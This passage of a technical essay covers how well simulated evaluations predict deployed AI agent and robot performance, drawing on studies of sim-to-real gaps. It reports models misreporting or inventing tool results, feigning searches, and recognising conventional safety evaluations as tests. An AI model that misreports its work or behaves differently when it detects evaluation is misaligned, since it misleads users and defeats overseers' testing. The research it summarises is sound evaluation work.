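A correlation of 0.6 is optimistic for the refund agent. If it succeeds in 90% of sandbox cases and 78% of real ones, the correlation between the two results is at most 0.63, and only if every request that fails in the sandbox also fails in deployment. The retailer could run each sandbox case many times and use the share of successes instead of a single result. Luo and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the real score from the sandbox score and other features of the case. This can raise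 the correlation, but pairs used for training cannot also be used in the estimate.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on a real robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and places them on a plate or in a box. They used about 120 objects and simulated copies of them and calculated 90% confidence intervals from 60 paired evaluations and hundreds of extra simulations.

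| Test | Correlation | Saving in real evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One-task policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

With the one-task policy, the extra simulations shortened the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Luo and colleagues' formula suggests a larger gain, approaching a saving of about half at a correlation of 0.72. But that formula describes the variance of the best possible combination, while Badithela and colleagues use the simpler correction and intervals valid for any number of trials. They warn that intervals based on an estimated variance can be too narrow when there are few real trials.

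The last two rows use the same robot, policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality, which produced most of the correlation. Without that position, the simulator could not predict which of the remaining trials would fail. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on one set of cases holds for another, even for the same agent.

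The guarantee also requires the paired and extra cases to come from the same distribution. No large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took their extra simulated objects from an online collection, after removing kinds with no counterpart among the real ones. The pairs correct for errors in simulating the toy kitchen items, but not for differences between those items and the online collection. The retailer could avoid this problem because it can build every sandbox case from a real request.

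Luo and colleagues report more precise estimates in tests with self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a benchmark for fine robot manipulation that also applies the method, using paired real trials to correct scores from scenes reconstructed in 3D.

### Bounds that allow for a specified shift

Vincent and colleagues also derive bounds for evaluators who have only simulated episodes but assume a limit, α, on the difference between simulated and real results. Under this assumption, the real failure rate on a pass-or-fail task exceeds the simulated one by at most α, so the robust bound is the ordinary bound plus α. If the refund agent fails in 100 of 1,000 sandbox cases, its sandbox failure rate is at most 0.117 with 95% confidence. With α = 0.08, its real failure rate is at most 0.197, so it meets the 80% requirement.

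In this case α is the largest gap the retailer considers possible, so the retailer has assumed what it wanted to find out. The method is more useful for graded costs, where α limits how much less likely costs are to stay below any given level in reality than in simulation. The evaluator can then bound the average cost or the average of the worst few per cent.

Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing α from past experience or estimating it by comparing simulated and real runs. An estimate from 100 real cases has a margin of at least 0.12, so it is no more precise than measuring the agent directly. Relying on past experience requires no new real-world data, but the gap could be 0.05 at one release and 0.15 at the next.

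In tests that varied the randomness of a simulated four-legged robot's starting position, the robust bounds held with at least the stated confidence whenever the shift was within α. If the evaluator ignores the shift, the actual confidence can fall far below the stated level. For example, if the refund agent fails in 10% of sandbox cases and 15% of real ones, a nominal 95% confidence bound calculated from 1,000 sandbox cases would cover the real rate less than 1% of the time.

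### Why not just measure performance directly?

One objection to robust models is that anyone with enough real data to calibrate one could have measured the agent's performance directly. This largely holds for one agent at a fixed task. Direct measurement with a margin of 0.08 takes about 234 real cases, whereas the lemma needs hundreds of thousands of replies to every situation for a bound of the same size.

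The objection is weaker when the evaluator knows the structure of the environment and lacks only a few numbers. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) studied a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were hidden from the training algorithm, with a second simulator standing in for reality. A controller trained on wrong guesses for the two values scored −771, where higher is better. Ten measurement runs raised the score to −344, and 50 raised it only to −337. By comparison, ten whole episodes would give a margin of about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

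But Rizvi and Tomar were measuring how well a trained controller performs, not proving a bound. Even after 50 runs, their estimates of the pendulum's mass and length were still well off, with an average error of 0.64 compared with 1.12 for the initial guess, partly because sensor noise biased the fit. An uncertainty set that shrank around these estimates as data accumulated could therefore exclude the true values. They also say that their result doesn't extend to simulators that omit something important, such as friction or delay. The result may apply to the retailer's simulation of a tool whose only unknown is how often it times out, but it doesn't apply to the simulation of its customers.

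One reason to collect step data is that the retailer can reuse it. A direct trial measures one policy, so each new prompt or model needs another trial, while data on how the payment service responds apply to any agent that calls it. This is a good reason to collect data on tools, since a few hundred calls may be enough for each situation. It is a much weaker reason to collect data on customers, because the 4.2 million replies calculated above for 60 combinations would require 210,000 cases of 20 steps. With that many cases, the retailer could test about 900 agents directly, at 234 cases each.

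The coverage of the real-world data also limits how far a simulation can be reused. When Ahmed and Khalil ran Claude Opus 5.5 in the simulation they had built from GPT-6.1 Sol's attempt, businesses that the human workers had never dealt with appeared more often in its logs than in GPT-6.1 Sol's. They expect the same problem if someone trains an agent in the simulation, because training would lead the agent into situations that the real attempt never reached. The retailer would then have to collect new data in those situations or accept a looser bound.

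Robust models have a clearer advantage when an action is too dangerous to try. Chow and colleagues note that managers often refuse to deploy an untested policy without some guarantee, so direct measurement may not be possible. Step data may already exist if staff take the same action, although unrecorded reasons for their decisions can bias it. If there is no such data, the retailer can count every case that involves the action as a failure. If the agent issues refunds above £5,000 in 1% of cases, this lowers its guaranteed score by at most 0.01. That share must also hold in deployment, which the retailer can ensure by blocking such refunds in software once they reach 1% of cases.

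Measuring rare failures directly takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the agent pays a customer twice in fewer than one case in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 real cases without a double payment. With a model of how the failure happens, the retailer can divide it into parts that are easier to test. A double payment requires the agent to send a duplicate request and the payment service to accept it. If 368 real cases produce no duplicate requests, and the service rejects 368 duplicates that the retailer sends on purpose, the retailer can be 95% confident that both probabilities are at most 0.01. Multiplying these limits gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 from 736 tests.

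The multiplication is valid only if the service rejects the agent's duplicates as reliably as the deliberate ones. A brief outage could break this assumption by causing both a duplicate payment and the failure to reject it. If the service loses its record of the first payment before it sends a confirmation, the agent will try again and the service won't be able to detect the duplicate.

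## How large the gap was where both sides were measured

Several teams have scored the same model or agent both in simulation and with real people or equipment. Their results show how large the gap was and how it compares with the limits given by the worst-case formulas.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In the largest comparison, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took anonymised conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After release, the team ran the same grader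 on the new model's real replies.

Real people wrote all the user messages in each conversation, so this method needs no simulated customer. The earlier replies, however, came from the previous model. The method covers only one reply from the new model, because nobody knows how the user would have answered it. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

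The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release. After release, the team improved the simulation and registered final forecasts a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The team compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and the existing test predicted 7 (54%). In three of its six misses, the existing test found no extremist content from either model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing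 test in 16.

Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better than this simple forecast, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours: 8 of the 11 whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. It did better than estimates from the existing test (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this result as confirmed because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

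The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

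The largest error, in the first row, was an underestimate by a factor of 21. For tool results, the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high. If the score is the share of replies free of a behaviour, forecasting too low a rate for that behaviour produces a positive gap.

On that scale, the largest gap is only 0.002, for invented facts, and the 21-fold error is a gap of only 0.0003. A bound of 0.08, which would satisfy the retailer for its success rate, would allow 8,000 extra cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. To be useful for rare harms, a bound must be about as small as the rate the evaluator is worried about.

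### Where the forecasting errors came from

The simulated rate may have differed from the real rate because users asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulated setting differed from the live service. To separate these causes, the team repeated the simulation after release using people's actual conversations with GPT-5.4. The difference between the two simulations measures the effect of the changed prompts. Any difference between the second simulation and the real rate comes from the simulated environment.

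The total error is the product of the two factors, which can partly cancel. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with a different software pipeline from the live service's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

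An evaluator can look for this kind of fault before release by replaying the old agent on its own logged conversations. If the old agent misbehaves less often in the replay than it did in the logs, something is wrong with the simulated environment. The check can miss faults that affect only the new agent, such as a flaw in a simulated tool that the old agent never used.

Changes in the prompts are harder to control. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A gap measured in March may therefore not hold in June. The method's average error rose from 1.75-fold with recent private data to 2.44-fold with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

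The study's closest result to a guarantee is a limit on how often new kinds of misbehaviour occur. Its audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. The team assumed that at most ten existed and that the audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 appears 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Under those assumptions, the team could be 95% confident that no new kind occurred at that rate or above.

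This statement relies on post-release data, so it could not have informed the release decision. The only evidence that the audit catches new behaviours is one earlier case, in which GPT-5.1 began using the browser as a calculator. The audit would have caught this in a simulation of that release. Simulations are likely to miss much rarer failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

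### Simulated tools and recognisable tests

The team replayed conversations in which the model uses tools by having another language model supply the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

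A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received the beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The same limit applies to the judge's accuracy as to AUROC, so an accuracy of 88.4% implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.52 between real and simulated endings. An accuracy of 50.5% implies almost no distance, although a better judge might still tell the endings apart. The team had also spent eight rounds improving the simulation against this judge, but they strengthened the judge too.

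The replays were much harder to recognise as simulations than conventional evaluations were. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. These rates alone imply a distance of at least 0.93 between the conventional evaluations and real use. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, so it was at most about 14%.

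The model's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. It mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in safety evaluations, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It discussed how the model's work would be checked in 62% to 76% of safety evaluations and 0.12% of real conversations. Replays were again close to real use, as expected, because everything in a replay except the last reply is real. The retailer would lose this advantage once it needed a simulated customer to continue the conversation.

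### The same agent with simulated and human customers

Zhou and colleagues measured how simulated customers affect an agent's success rate. They gave the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, 165 shop and airline tasks from *τ-bench*, first with 451 people playing the customers and then with each of 31 language models in that role. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer, so the largest overstatement was 14.2 percentage points.

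The agent appeared to perform better with most general-purpose models standing in for people than it did with real people. It appeared to perform worse than it did with real people when the stand-ins were four models trained to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the case took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three messages. Overall, 29.0% of messages from people had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

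In a trial on 50 tasks, prompting the simulated customer to behave more like a person widened the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The average difference, measured separately for tasks of different difficulty, rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The new prompt for GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, included instructions to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The model's politeness fell closer to the human level, but it also expressed too much uncertainty.

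On the full set of tasks, the simulators in the study's main table differed from people by 0.096 to 0.22 on the same measure. Two groups of people differed from each other by 0.081, so much of the difference for the best simulators may be noise.

The human side of this comparison isn't a real deployment either, because the participants were playing a role and had no parcel of their own to return. The team also kept only conversations in which an automatic judge was satisfied with the participant's performance, whereas a real shop has to deal with difficult customers too. The true gap could therefore be larger than 14 points. The figures also depend on the benchmark's scoring script. Of the cases the script marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% to be successes, and of those it marked as passes, they considered 33% to be failures or only partial successes.

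### A robot in a home and in a copy of it

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a household robot's performance in a real home and in simulation. They rebuilt the home from photographs and measurements, then replayed recorded movements in the copy and adjusted its physics until the outcomes matched. They tested three systems, with 30 trials per task in each environment. One was a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot by writing programs. The other two were trained models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Scores run from 0 to 100.

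| System | Average, simulated | Average, real | Open-ended tasks, simulated | Open-ended tasks, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (GPT-6 Astra) | 34.2 | 31.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The averages cover five abilities, such as finding out what needs doing and recovering from a failed grasp. Of the 18 separate scores for these abilities and the open-ended tasks, 14 were lower in the real home. The largest fall, from 42.7 to 30.0, was in InternVLA-A1.5's score for coping with disturbances, such as somebody moving a coffee machine while the robot was pouring beans into it.

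The coding agent gives the cleanest comparison because the two trained models seem to have learned from simulated demonstrations for one test and real ones for the other. If so, each model's two scores come from different policies. The coding agent's scores fell by an average of 2.3 points, which could easily be chance with only 30 trials per task.

A low score in simulation also limits how large the gap can be. OpenWAM-Alpha lost only 2.4 points on the open-ended tasks, but that was its whole score, so the overstatement was as large as it could be. An evaluator who saw only the 2.4-point gap might conclude that the simulation was accurate. Mao and colleagues limit their claims to the systems and tasks they tested.

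### Stress tests that imitate deployment

In a stress test, researchers add faults to a simulation and measure how much the score drops. This shows how much a fault matters when it occurs, but its effect on the deployed score also depends on how often it occurs in real use.

Another team, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 tool-use tasks from five benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways. Each alteration copies a fault that developers had reported or researchers had documented. The team tested 21 models and grouped the faults by the parts of the decision process:

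- Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.
- Extra tools with the same or similar names usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points.
- Misleading tool names, or misleading notes about cost and speed, lowered it by about 40 points.
- Errors returned by the first tool call, such as timeouts, lowered it by about 30 points.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. For example, tool errors lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter LoopTool model by 39.6 points and that of the 8-billion-parameter model by 29.6.

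In the last group, the first tool call failed in every test. If live tools fail in 2% of the retailer's cases, a loss of 30 points in those cases would lower the overall score by only 0.6 points, so the retailer can't use the 30 points to forecast its own gap.

These results are more useful as inputs to a robust model, which depends on how much each bad reply lowers the agent's chance of success. The earlier calculation assumed that the refund agent keeps 80% of that chance after a bad reply. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 70.9% of ordinary tasks and 43.3% of tasks with a tool error, so it kept about 61%. No AI model in the test kept more than about 68%.

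Replacing 80% with 61% lowers the refund agent's robust value from 0.865 to about 0.83 and raises the bound on the gap from 0.035 to about 0.07. After allowing for sampling error, the guaranteed score would be about 0.81, still just above the required 0.80. But a valid bound must use the effect of the worst permitted reply at every stage, and 61% is an average over six kinds of error in short tasks that gave the model one chance to recover.

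The language figures that Liu and colleagues cite need the same conversion. For one model, Granite 4.0-H-Small, the share of tool calls with errors was 4.0% for requests in English, 40.5% in Chinese, 24.5% in Hindi and 19.0% in Igbo. If 5% of the retailer's customers wrote in Chinese and the rest in English, the overall error rate would rise by about 1.8 percentage points.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied programs that control traffic lights. They trained each program in one traffic simulator and tested it in a second, which stood in for real streets. The ten road networks they used were modelled on five real locations. They first adjusted the simulators so that the programs did about equally well in both, then added one kind of mismatch at a time so they could attribute any loss in performance to it.

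Performance fell under all four kinds of mismatch. Delays between a decision and the change of traffic lights lowered it most, but were also among the easiest problems to correct. For the harder problems, a correction that helped on one road network could make things worse on another. Similarly, a retailer that corrected its simulated customer for small refunds might make it less accurate for large ones.

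### The measured gaps against the formulas

The table compares the measured gaps with the simulation lemma's bound. It ignores sampling error and puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1. The first row counts the user's prompt and the model's reply as two steps. The second assumes 20 steps per case, as for the refund agent, and uses the simulated customer with the largest gap. The third assumes 200 steps, the robot benchmark's limit on model responses per trial.

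| Comparison | Steps | Measured gap | Lemma's bound if e = 0.01 | Smallest e that allows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, replies without invented facts | 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 with simulated and human customers | 20 | 0.142 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| GPT-6 Astra controlling a robot | 200 | 0.023 | 0.87 | 0.0001 |

The last column uses the lemma in reverse, to get a minimum simulator error from the measured gap. A gap of 0.142 over 20 steps is possible only if the simulator's error was at least 0.008 somewhere, so an evaluator who had assumed an error of at most 0.005 would have been wrong. This is the main way to test a bound with a measured gap.

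None of these teams measured the error per step, so 0.01 is only an example. For the simulated customers, the real figure is probably far higher. GPT-4o and people differed by 0.28 in the share of very short messages. If that were the error at each of ten customer turns, the lemma would allow a gap of 0.96, almost seven times the largest one measured. The lemma is so loose here because most of the differences had little effect on the results. For example, the agent could find the order whether the customer wrote three words or three sentences.

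The largest measured gap, even with a margin added, can't replace the bound given by the formulas, because it comes from one deployment and a worst-case bound covers every deployment that satisfies its assumptions. If a measured gap exceeds the bound, at least one assumption was false, but a smaller gap doesn't show that the bound is valid, because that deployment may have been an easy one.

The typical error in OpenAI's forecasts was a poor guide to the largest one. For GPT-5.4, the median error was about 1.5-fold, but the forecast for the use of the browser as a calculator was wrong by a factor of 21. An evaluator who had checked every other behaviour would have found no error above about 3.5-fold.

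Measuring more releases only slowly reduces the chance that the next one's largest error will exceed all earlier errors. If releases were random draws from the same source, that chance would be 1/(n + 1) after n releases. With three releases, as in OpenAI's study, it would be 1 in 4, and reducing it to 5% would take 19 releases. In practice, new releases are not random draws, because developers change the model, its tools and the simulation itself.

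The record also leaves out some of the most worrying cases, because developers can compare forecasts with production only for models they release. If a developer cancels a release because the tests went badly, the model has no deployed score.
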